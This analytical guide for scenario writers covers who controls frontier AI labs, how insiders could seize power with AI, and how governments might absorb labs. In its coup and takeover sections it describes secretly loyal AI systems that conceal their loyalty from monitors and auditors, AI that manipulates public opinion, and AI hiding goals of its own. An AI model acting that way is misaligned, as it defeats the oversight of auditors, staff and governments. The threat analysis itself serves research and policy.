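According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which retells an Associated Press report, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors outright, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Most accounts instead give the trust four of the seven seats.

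If this is right, the founders can block a seventh director they dislike, and the trust can refuse to nominate one the founders would prefer. Either side can keep the seat empty, which leaves three directors on each side.

Something close to this happened before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that in October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. Read literally, that would have let Dario Amodei settle a tied vote on his own dismissal, although a conflict-of-interest rule might have stopped him. The trust was then entitled to a board majority but did not have one. A scenario could easily leave out a vacancy like this, which would have decided the outcome of the vote.

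#### What each side can block

The trust can stop the founders from choosing most of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would need directors to agree to do it. It also cannot veto a training run, an internal deployment or a release.

The founders can defeat any shareholder proposal and any attempt by other shareholders to remove the three directors they elect. They can also obstruct a merger or a hostile bid, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. They cannot remove the trust's three directors.

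The founders may be able to abolish the trust, however. Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), based on a report by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders would have to agree. A scenario writer needs to know whether Founder LLC's share counts in that vote. If it does, the seven need nobody else. If it does not, they would have to win over employees or outside investors. Either way, any one founder can block the change, so each has more power on this question than on any other.

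The prospectus does not make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Without better information, the approval column for the first four decisions should probably read "management", with an asterisk.

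A scenario that runs into the 2030s also needs to account for a later change to the board. The Standard reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, anyone trying to take over the board would have to win two annual elections, which gives others time to notice.

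### Meta and Google DeepMind

At Meta and Google DeepMind no trust or nonprofit sits above the board, and their maps are simpler.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins a shareholder vote | Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares carry extra votes | It has no public shareholders; at its parent, Alphabet, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half the votes |
| Who can replace the head of AI work | Zuckerberg | Alphabet's management |
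| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Alphabet's management, for DeepMind's Demis Hassabis |
| Trust or nonprofit above the board | None | None |

At Meta, most rows of a control map end with the same person, but he still faces outside pressure. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The shareholders could not force a change, so in a realistic scenario a court or regulator is more likely to check Meta than a shareholder vote is.

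The usual mistake in mapping who can decide at Google DeepMind is to leave out its parent company, Alphabet. If the heads of several labs agreed to pause their largest training runs for a month, Zuckerberg could order the pause at Meta immediately, and nobody there could outvote him. Hassabis would probably need approval from Alphabet, which also has its search and cloud businesses to consider.

### Whether the structures bind

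In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) asks whether an AI company's legal structure affects what it does. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. Lévesque compares Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three end up following the market and choosing money over mission when the two conflict.

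Her explanation is that advanced AI is so expensive to build that a lab must keep investors willing to fund it, whatever its charter requires. Anthropic, for instance, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI has also changed its structure as it grew, from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company and then to a public benefit corporation. A safeguard is weaker than it looks when signed if the company can renegotiate it whenever it needs money.

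The companies argue that their structures exist to resist this pressure. In its filing, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the arrangement may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. Seven people hold control of Anthropic, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk alone. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

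Legal form can matter in an extreme case. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

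But protecting a company from its investors does not make it accountable to the public. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, has a similar worry about OpenAI's directors, most of whom also sit on the board of a business that could make enormous profits.

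Lévesque is probably right about the general direction. Her comparison is less informative about single decisions, because companies in the same race would behave alike in most respects even if their structures made some difference. The two delays at OpenAI suggest that a committee can hold up a release, at least when the company loses little by waiting. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the company has to give something up for the public benefit. So a writer should specify what the company would lose from each veto in the story. A committee that holds up a product for two weeks is easy to believe, but one that gives up a three-month lead over a rival needs more explanation, such as a member ready to resign in public or a regulator who has already seen the evidence.

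Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a stricter test. An answer to who can stop a system should include a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that has been used or tested. OpenAI comes close on releases because it can name Kolter and point to the October 2025 agreement and two delays. It has nothing comparable for internal use. Anthropic can name its trustees and date their powers, but the trustees choose directors, which is not the same as stopping a model.

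The authors add that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to block them. By that measure, the most useful part of Kolter's testimony may be his remark about requests for more information. In a scenario, a committee that keeps asking difficult questions may have more influence than one that has a veto but never uses it.

### Staff who can leave

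The employees who brought Altman back had power because they could all resign and find other jobs, and OpenAI was worth little without people who knew how to train its models. They had no vote, and no charter listed them as a check on the board.

Resignations do not always work like this. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and OpenAI kept going, though it now had a new competitor. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. One resignation can publicise a worry, but it does not stop the lab's work.

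In 2023 roughly nine in ten employees threatened, within days, to leave together for a company with enough computing power to employ them all. If any of these conditions had been missing, the board might have held out. A writer can estimate how strongly the threat of staff leaving checks a decision by asking how many people the decision needs, how quickly they would hear about it, and where they could go together. The check is strong when a board dismisses a popular chief executive, because everyone hears at once, but weak when a small group quietly changes a model specification. It also weakens as AI systems take over the work that makes staff hard to replace.

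Employees don't always use their power in favour of caution. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated its board, the one body with the authority to overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though surely unevenly distributed. Someone that wealthy can afford to resign on principle, but they also stand to lose a great deal if a safety decision hurts the share price. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thinks founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over a delayed release and neutralise its control.

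Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic's seventh board seat is filled and the trust's directors vote four to three to dismiss Dario Amodei because he refuses to delay a model. The vote formally removes him, but his fellow founders include the company's president, chief compute officer, chief scientist, chief architect and head of research into how models work internally. If those five quit and a rival offers jobs to anyone who follows, the directors have a few days to persuade several thousand people to stay. The evidence they can show staff about the model will probably matter more than the vote.

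## Writing a path by which insiders take control

A chief executive who wants more power than the company's rules allow normally needs engineers to do the work and security staff to ignore it. Any of them can refuse, call a journalist or threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A scenario about an insider takeover has to explain why none of them does.

The fullest explanation so far of how insiders could take control is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are most likely to try.

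### Three checks that advanced AI could remove

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders limits what any leader can do. An AI workforce with singular loyalty, meaning that it openly obeys one leader or a small group above law and institutions, removes that check. Anyone who already runs a company, an army or a government could create such a workforce, and could have ordinary reasons for wanting one.

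In one of Forethought's examples, a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. The lab now has a workforce that will carry out harmful orders as long as they are legal, even though nobody in the example is planning a coup.

Forethought proposes rules in model specifications and government contracts under which AI systems should obey the law and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each control a few machines, or large operations could require approval from several officials.

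A drawback of the rules is that perfectly law-abiding AI systems could make countries too hard to change. Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP, raised this worry in the episode *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, pointing out that the United States began by breaking British law. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much.

An institution may reject AI systems that are openly obedient to one party and still buy systems with a secret loyalty, meaning that they covertly advance one party's interests while appearing to serve everyone. Inspection fails as a check here, because a defence ministry could test such a system for months without learning whom it would serve in a crisis. Forethought considers company executives the most likely to instil a secret loyalty, especially once AI systems have replaced the engineers who might have noticed.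 A senior employee, an official or a foreign government might also succeed in doing so.

Some early evidence suggests that this can happen. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that researchers can already produce simple secret loyalties that auditors miss when they see only a model's answers. The paper also mentions a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither case comes close to a coup, and the second may not have been deliberate.

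Forethought wants outside auditors to see a model's internal workings and training data as well as its answers. Inside the lab, different teams should control different stages of development, several people should review the code, and security should hold against the most senior executives.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Normally, if one group uses AI to plan something dangerous, others can use equally good AI to find out and respond, but under exclusive access they don't have equally good AI. A company's leaders may get exclusive access without trying, since they have their models before anyone else does, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in the company to get it.

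Exclusive access is often easier for scenario writers to use than singular or secret loyalties, because it can matter before the AI systems are deployed outside the lab. Those loyalties are most dangerous once governments and armies have deployed the systems widely.

Forethought proposes sharing the capabilities, though not all with the same people. It would give most people access to help with strategy, and give hacking skills first to defenders of important systems. Employees and auditors would share the ability to do AI research, and several government bodies would oversee weapons work. Sharing a dangerous capability also makes it more likely to reach terrorists or hostile states, so a writer can have well-meaning people oppose sharing it.

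The three factors can reinforce each other. In another of Forethought's examples, an invented official called Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the project nears superintelligence, he has these systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him, on the advice of an AI that nobody else can use. No outside body has the skill to find the hidden loyalties, because the project has outpaced every rival. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, military robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

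One appointment gives Reeves a lot of power. A writer who borrows the plot should explain who gave him that authority and why nobody limited it when he started dismissing people.

### A takeover as a chain of conditions

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025, uses the company and timetable of AI 2027 to tell a longer story. In July 2027, the chief executive of OpenBrain expects the government to realize how important AI is and push him aside. By the end of August, the company's AI systems are secretly loyal to him. The government then creates an oversight committee, which wrongly believes it is in charge. Over the next year and a half, the president closes down rival American projects, OpenBrain's systems spread through the economy and the armed forces, and an ally of the chief executive wins the presidency.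 The chief executive ends up making the decisions, like a Japanese shogun, while the president keeps the title.

The story depends on six conditions, most of which Kastner states openly.

**Alignment works.** The leading AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend. Otherwise the chief executive would hand power to the machines rather than himself. Kastner notes that safety researchers tend to doubt this condition and says it might very well be false.

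**Hidden goals are hard to detect.** Either the tests are not good enough, or good tests exist and the institution fails to use them.

**One company leads clearly.** OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals when the chief executive moves against them in early 2028. If several labs were equally advanced, any one of them would find it harder to act against the government and the rest of society.

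**The chief executive wants power and acts on it.** Kastner leaves readers to judge how likely this is. His chief executive hopes to cure diseases and also likes being in control, and both motives lead him to the same choice. People in the industry have long taken the possibility seriously. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman include an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, objected to a structure that would have let the email's recipient become a dictator.

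**Internal checks are weak in several ways at once.** The chief executive has wide access to company systems and a private AI model that refuses nothing and keeps no records. Staff give him further permissions without independent approval, and the company's board never appears in the story. The company built its monitoring mainly to catch spies and hackers, not to watch its own chief executive. AI systems now do most of the research, so few people could notice anything odd, and secrecy keeps those few from sharing what they see.

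**The government acts too late.** Its committee takes away the chief executive's special access, which would have stopped him in July but makes no difference now that the systems are loyal to him. Rival companies later persuade the government to let them examine OpenBrain's AI. Their tests find nothing, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining suspicions to envy.

The last three conditions also affect each other. The chief executive acts in August because he can see oversight coming. A government gives someone like him a deadline if it spends months announcing its plans instead of quietly sending in inspectors first. A leader who wants power has probably been weakening the internal checks for years.

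The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent this kind of takeover, and far more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing their own goals. It suggests early transparency, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, including the chief executive. Powerful models should follow the published rules even when used only by insiders, and ideally no single person or AI system would understand all of the security arrangements.

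### How a chain produces a number

Members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI systems do not take over. They call these figures guesses. The probability is higher if takeovers by small groups are counted too.

Such a figure could come from giving each condition a probability and multiplying them. Each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier conditions holding. The numbers below are invented and do not come from Kastner or his colleagues. The calculation assumes that AI systems do not take over, and that a chief executive who meets all six conditions succeeds.

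| Condition, if all those above it hold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment works | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Hidden goals are hard to detect | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| One company leads clearly | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Its chief executive wants power and acts | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Internal checks are too weak | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| The government arrives late | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| **All six hold** | **2.2%** | **6.0%** | **20.5%** |

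The middle result is 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.06. The low and high columns differ by at most 30 percentage points in any row, yet their results differ by a factor of more than nine. Two people could therefore roughly agree on how likely each step is and still end up at opposite ends of the team's range.

The result is most sensitive to the condition whose probability can change by the largest proportion. Doubling the chance that the chief executive acts, from 40 to 80 per cent, doubles the middle result to 12 per cent, while making alignment certain raises it only to about 7 per cent. A safeguard that halves the chance that internal checks fail would halve the middle result to 3 per cent, and so would halving the chance that the government is late.

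Using ordinary probabilities instead of conditional ones is an easy mistake. Suppose governments in general arrive late 50 per cent of the time. A company whose internal checks have already failed is probably secretive, so the chance in its case might be 70 per cent. Using 50 per cent would put the probability of the whole path at 4.3 per cent instead of 6.0 per cent.

The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Six steps at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent, but twelve give 7 per cent. A sceptic can make almost any story look unlikely by splitting its steps, unless the later probabilities rise to reflect what the earlier ones already assume. A chain also covers only one route. If a chief executive could also take power through exclusive access with no hidden loyalty, the writer has to add the chance that this happens when the first route fails.

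Davidson's own estimate shows how rough this reasoning is. On AXRP he gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by any route, and called the number "very made up". He justified it by imagining two doubtful steps, each about 40 per cent likely, which would give 16 per cent, not 10. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president might attempt a coup.

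His 10 per cent is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's range of 2 to 20 per cent. His estimate covers presidents as well as chief executives, and only the project's range assumes that AI takeover has been avoided. Someone who thinks AI takeover has a 40 per cent chance would therefore multiply the project's range by 0.6, which gives 1.2 to 12 per cent overall.

### A lone leader, a small group or an open rewrite

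The chief executive in Kastner's story acts almost alone, but a writer can change that without changing much else.

| | Lone leader | Small group | Openly altered specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows | One person and some AI systems | A few senior people | Much of the leadership, perhaps many staff |
| Check that has to fail | Limits on one person's access | A member's willingness to refuse or report | The power of the board, staff or regulators to object |
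| What could undo it | A later discovery, or AI that was never loyal | A quarrel over who is in charge | A new leader who changes the document back |

A small group has more combined access than one person acting alone, and leaves fewer potential whistleblowers outside it. Davidson thinks the most dangerous group would combine the people who shape a model's behaviour with those who test it, which is a good reason to keep the two roles separate. But Kastner points out that capable AI reduces the need for human allies, and that many of today's best-known authoritarian regimes look more like the work of one person than of a conspiracy. Many people may help such a leader while knowing very little of the plan.

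Kastner also sketches a version with no real secret. The lab's model specification is long, and vague about what happens when instructions conflict, and the chief executive changes it so that the model tends to resolve conflicts in his favor. The public sees only a summary that leaves this out. Some employees notice, but they are loyal to him or feel they can't do anything about it.

This open version needs the least technology, and writers probably use it too little. The chief executive doesn't have to fool an expert audit, and he can defend each change as ordinary management. Davidson similarly argues that a president can openly demand obedient AI and claim a legitimate reason. A secret loyalty, by contrast, leaves evidence in the model, and if a copy survives, someone may find it five years later with a better test. The open version also lets other characters argue about what is happening,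 which they can't do until very late if the plot is hidden.

Readers of Kastner's story suggested variations: a president in place of the chief executive, a power struggle inside the group that takes over, two or three equal companies where only one has an ambitious leader, and a company with good security against its own executives. The last would be the most useful to a lab because it would show which safeguards the plotters have to get past and which they can ignore.

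### Can alignment work if nobody can check it?

Kastner admits that his first two conditions are in tension. If developers can't tell what goals an AI system has, it is hard to see how they could be sure of giving it the right ones. In the invented example, halving the chance that hidden goals are hard to detect, from 60 to 30 per cent, also halves the middle result.

A training method can work even if nobody can prove that it does. Detection may also fail for institutional reasons. For example, the company may have a good test that nobody runs on the chief executive's projects. A writer who wants training to work and detection to fail should rely on the institutional explanation, because then the two conditions don't contradict each other.

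The chief executive has a related problem, because an AI system that can hide its loyalty to him could also be hiding goals of its own. Filan suggested that this should frighten executives, who already lead comfortable lives. An executive who was 95 per cent sure of the system's loyalty would still be accepting a 5 per cent chance of putting an AI in charge instead of himself.

Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than any outside auditor, and so have good reason to trust a system that outsiders could not read. He also thought that a company willing to deploy a risky model anyway would not add much danger by making it loyal. Filan answered that a coup would involve giving the system more power, and sooner. Davidson agreed that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate for this reason.

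A reader in the forum discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* argued that the story requires a model that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive from the company's monitoring and pass that loyalty on to its successor. The reader added that such a model could probably do the same for any goals, including its own. Kastner himself notes that a loyal AI helping a chief executive would look the same from outside as a disloyal one using him.

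This makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely than an attempt at one. Insiders might still try to take over, because people who want power often overrate their control of those who help them. A careful scenario would leave open, at least for a while, who is really in charge.

### Rivals, staff and everyone else who would lose

Close rivals are a more practical obstacle. On AXRP, Davidson argued that two separate labs would bring much of the benefit of many, because each could use its AI to check the other's for secret loyalties. An army could also use both labs' systems, with one controlling a robot and the other able to shut it down.

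Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is similarly hopeful. He expects the main ingredients of a dangerous secret loyalty, including the ability to conceal it, to come together within the next few years. But he thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than AI systems with goals of their own. Loyalties at different companies would be unrelated, so one company's model can check another's. Only a few people are plausible beneficiaries, and detecting the loyalty once would expose the person behind it.

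In Kastner's story, the president shuts down the rival American projects, supposedly to protect the country's lead over China, and gives their computing power to OpenBrain. The rival chief executives get permission to examine OpenBrain's AI only after this, using their own systems, which are by then too weak to find anything. Forethought adds that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do the research, and that a serious risk remains even with several similar companies. So a scenario should give the gap between the leading developer and its rivals both at the start of the story and at the time of the audit, and say whether the auditors can still publish what they find.

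Staff are harder to write out of the scenario. Davidson said it would backfire if a lab told its employees about a coup and asked them to keep quiet, because they have friends and lives outside the company. A scenario can answer this objection by having nobody tell them. In Kastner's story, by August 2027 a few employees have granted access without knowing what it is for, and AI systems carry out the rest of the work.

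Whether a lone leader could believably take control depends on when the scenario is set. While people still do most of the lab's research, too many of them would see the work. The lone leader becomes believable only after the company has automated most of the jobs from which someone might notice, so a writer who sets an insider takeover earlier should choose the small group or the open rewrite. Even after that automation, designers could make the AI workforce report some of what employees would have noticed. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert several independent parties when anyone asks for help with a coup.

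A broader version of this objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a takeover, including other executives, politicians and the rich, so they all have a reason to stop it. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar accepted that this was the strongest argument against her view, but replied that a shared interest does not guarantee joint action. Events may move too fast, people may not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent change, and a war or mass unemployment may distract them. Some people who could resist may be making too much money from AI to want to.

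Hadshar also doubts that taking control requires a coup. Elections could continue while a few people decide which candidates stand and what voters hear about them. She thinks audits for secret loyalties are useful but narrow, and might only change who ends up with the power. Stopping one ambitious chief executive does little good if an equally ambitious president then gets control of the same systems.

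### Could the influence stay hidden?

The second half of Kastner's story is easier to doubt than the first. In it Agent-5, the loyal AI system, makes the chief executive popular by writing his speeches, favouring good news about him online and quietly undermining his opponents. A reader in the forum discussion guessed that influence subtle enough to escape notice could multiply the odds of success by ten at most. If the chief executive began with a 1 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 99), that would raise it to about 9 per cent (10 to 99), which is alarming but means he would still probably fail.

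The same reader compared Agent-5 with TikTok. He thought TikTok could not have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power a few years ago without the losers realising something was wrong. Another reader thought there was evidence that AI can nudge large groups of people, but none that it can get a particular person to make a particular decision.

Kastner answered that Agent-5 consists of millions of coordinated copies that know what each person wants, and that it is promoting someone already famous and powerful. Others pointed out that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as wildly superhuman at politics by then. The first reader accepted the correction and agreed that such a system would probably succeed.

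The disagreement is mostly about how capable the AI is, and the scenario assumes one capable enough for its plot to work. With a weaker AI, people could discover the manipulation, and the story could be about what happens next. The reader who raised the objection suggested a similar plot, in which fairly obvious interference is followed by a huge effort to discredit anyone who complains. A leader who controls only a company probably wouldn't survive that, though one who controls the courts or the security services might.

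### Does AI spread too slowly for this?

On another view, AI is a powerful but normal technology that companies, ministries and armies will take many years to adopt. Factories take time to build, and generals test new weapons before relying on them. By the time one lab's systems ran anything important, its rivals and regulators would have caught up.

Davidson partly supports this view. He expects armies to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one lab's model in every machine, and says a company might find it too hard to keep hidden control of them all. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already guard against foreign spies.

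Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, disagrees about the speed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that superintelligent systems would put enormous effort into robotics and create a robot economy within months. People who expect slow adoption doubt that superintelligence would overcome physical delays this quickly, so his argument will persuade only those who already believe it would.

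A better answer from Forethought is that some routes hardly depend on adoption. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. A president with exclusive access to the best political and legal advice could weaken courts and win elections without robots. This argument applies better to a head of state than to a chief executive, who starts without an army or legal powers and, in Kastner's story, needs more than a year of rapid adoption to reach the top.

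Slow adoption gives governments time to react, but it could also lengthen the period in which only a lab's own leaders use its best systems. Insiders might then spend years getting better advice than everyone who is supposed to supervise them.

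## Choosing whether the company keeps control or the state takes over

State absorption means a government takes over the direction of the leading lab through ownership, orders, a contract or a joint committee. A government can do this in small steps, each of which gives it control over different decisions. An official who can stop a release, for example, may have no say over how the company trains its next model. Scenario writers tend to make the takeover happen all at once, on the day the president learns what the lab has built.

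### From an accord to ownership

The arrangements below run from the least state control to the most.

| Arrangement | Who settles large training runs | Who settles internal use and release | Who settles the model specification | Route in American law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Company | Company | Company | None needed |
| Contract | Company | Company, except for what the government buys | Company, though the government can bargain over its own version | Ordinary purchasing law |
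| Mandatory oversight | Company, within a regulator's rules | Company, perhaps after a regulator approves | Company, but auditors may examine it | New law |
| Emergency stop order | Company, but the government can halt them | Company, but the government can halt both | Company, though a change may be the price of resuming | New law, or export controls in some cases |
| Joint committee | Committee | Committee | Committee | An agreement with the company |
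| Forced merger of projects | Head of the merged project | Head of the merged project | Head of the merged project | Almost certainly new law |
| Ownership | Managers whom the government appoints | The same managers | The same managers | A purchase, or a law that compensates the owners |

A stop order gives the government only a veto. Officials can keep a model switched off but can't make the company train a different one. A joint committee also gives the government a say in what the company does. How much control the company loses then depends on how many seats each side holds, the voting rules and who drafts the motions.

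In a forced merger, the rivals' executives lose nearly everything, but the leading lab's chief executive may gain, because the merged project needs a head and gets the rivals' computing power. A scenario can therefore have that chief executive lobby for the merger, a possibility few writers consider.

Governments can also skip steps or take several at once. AI 2027 goes from an amended contract to a joint committee, and then to a merger of the leading American labs, within months.

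### What American law already allows

Scenarios that need a legal power often use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. The president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities. In an AI scenario, these powers could give the government priority access to a lab's services or send chips to a favoured developer.

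The act also allows loans and purchase commitments, and lets the government demand information from industry. A less familiar provision protects competitors from antitrust law when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. This provision is probably the closest thing in existing law to a way to pool several labs' work, but the labs have to agree.

None of this clearly lets a president run a company. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A fictional president who declares the leading lab national property without that authority would have the same legal problem, and would probably face a lawsuit within hours. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews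 them, so a scenario set in 2029 has to assume that Congress has done so.

The model specification is the hardest case. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. An order for more use of an existing model is straightforward. If the government orders a version without the company's restrictions, the company can reply that it has never sold one. The government would answer that it wants the same product with fewer conditions.

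Buying the company avoids most of these problems if the owners will sell and Congress will pay. The federal government has already taken stakes in technology firms, as Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) mentions. But a minority stake usually leaves the same managers in charge.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon nearly forced a decision about the specification when it wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened both to invoke the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would push it out of military work. Dario Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic's models as a danger and the other as essential.

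The government chose the label, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, which suggests that the government could drop Anthropic because it had another supplier. If one lab were a year ahead of the others, officials would have no comparable supplier, and forcing the lab to comply would look much more attractive. Writers who give the leading lab a larger advantage should therefore also make a contract dispute more likely to end in a state takeover.

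A second episode that year came closer to a stop order. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that American export controls halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, but they made the two models unavailable for over two weeks without any new law or vote in Congress.

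### How far the United States had gone by late 2026

Formally, the United States was still at the voluntary end of the range. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the companies promised controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding".

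The accord moves some authority, but only within the companies and to the auditors they hire. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The agreement might change very little at a company like OpenAI, whose board already has a safety committee.

The government may have more influence than the accord suggests. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. In early August the White House met with the leading labs to discuss the rules for these models, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a rulebook that outsiders could not see. A company that depends on federal goodwill may treat private guidance as an order. In a scenario, the state could gain effective control this way long before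 it has any formal authority.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the force coordinates policy and, despite its name, is not a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Its charter also calls for better responses to AI incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force has no authority to approve a training run or change a specification.

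The force's membership is more suggestive. If a later emergency turned this group into the board of a national project, the people directing the leading AI systems would already include senior figures from the intelligence services and the military. Besides Clayton, the members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who publicly argued the Pentagon's side against Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

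#### Three ways to order a stop

Two bills introduced in July 2026 and a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in the autumn would each create a power to stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
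| What the government must show | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | An AI system escaping control in one of several listed ways, or unintended conduct that has caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use | Part or all of a covered system's operation | Training, release or use |

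*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, combines a stop power with routine oversight. The largest developers it covers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would also examine models that a company uses only internally. Verifiers would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the finding to the Commerce secretary, so executives could not suppress it.

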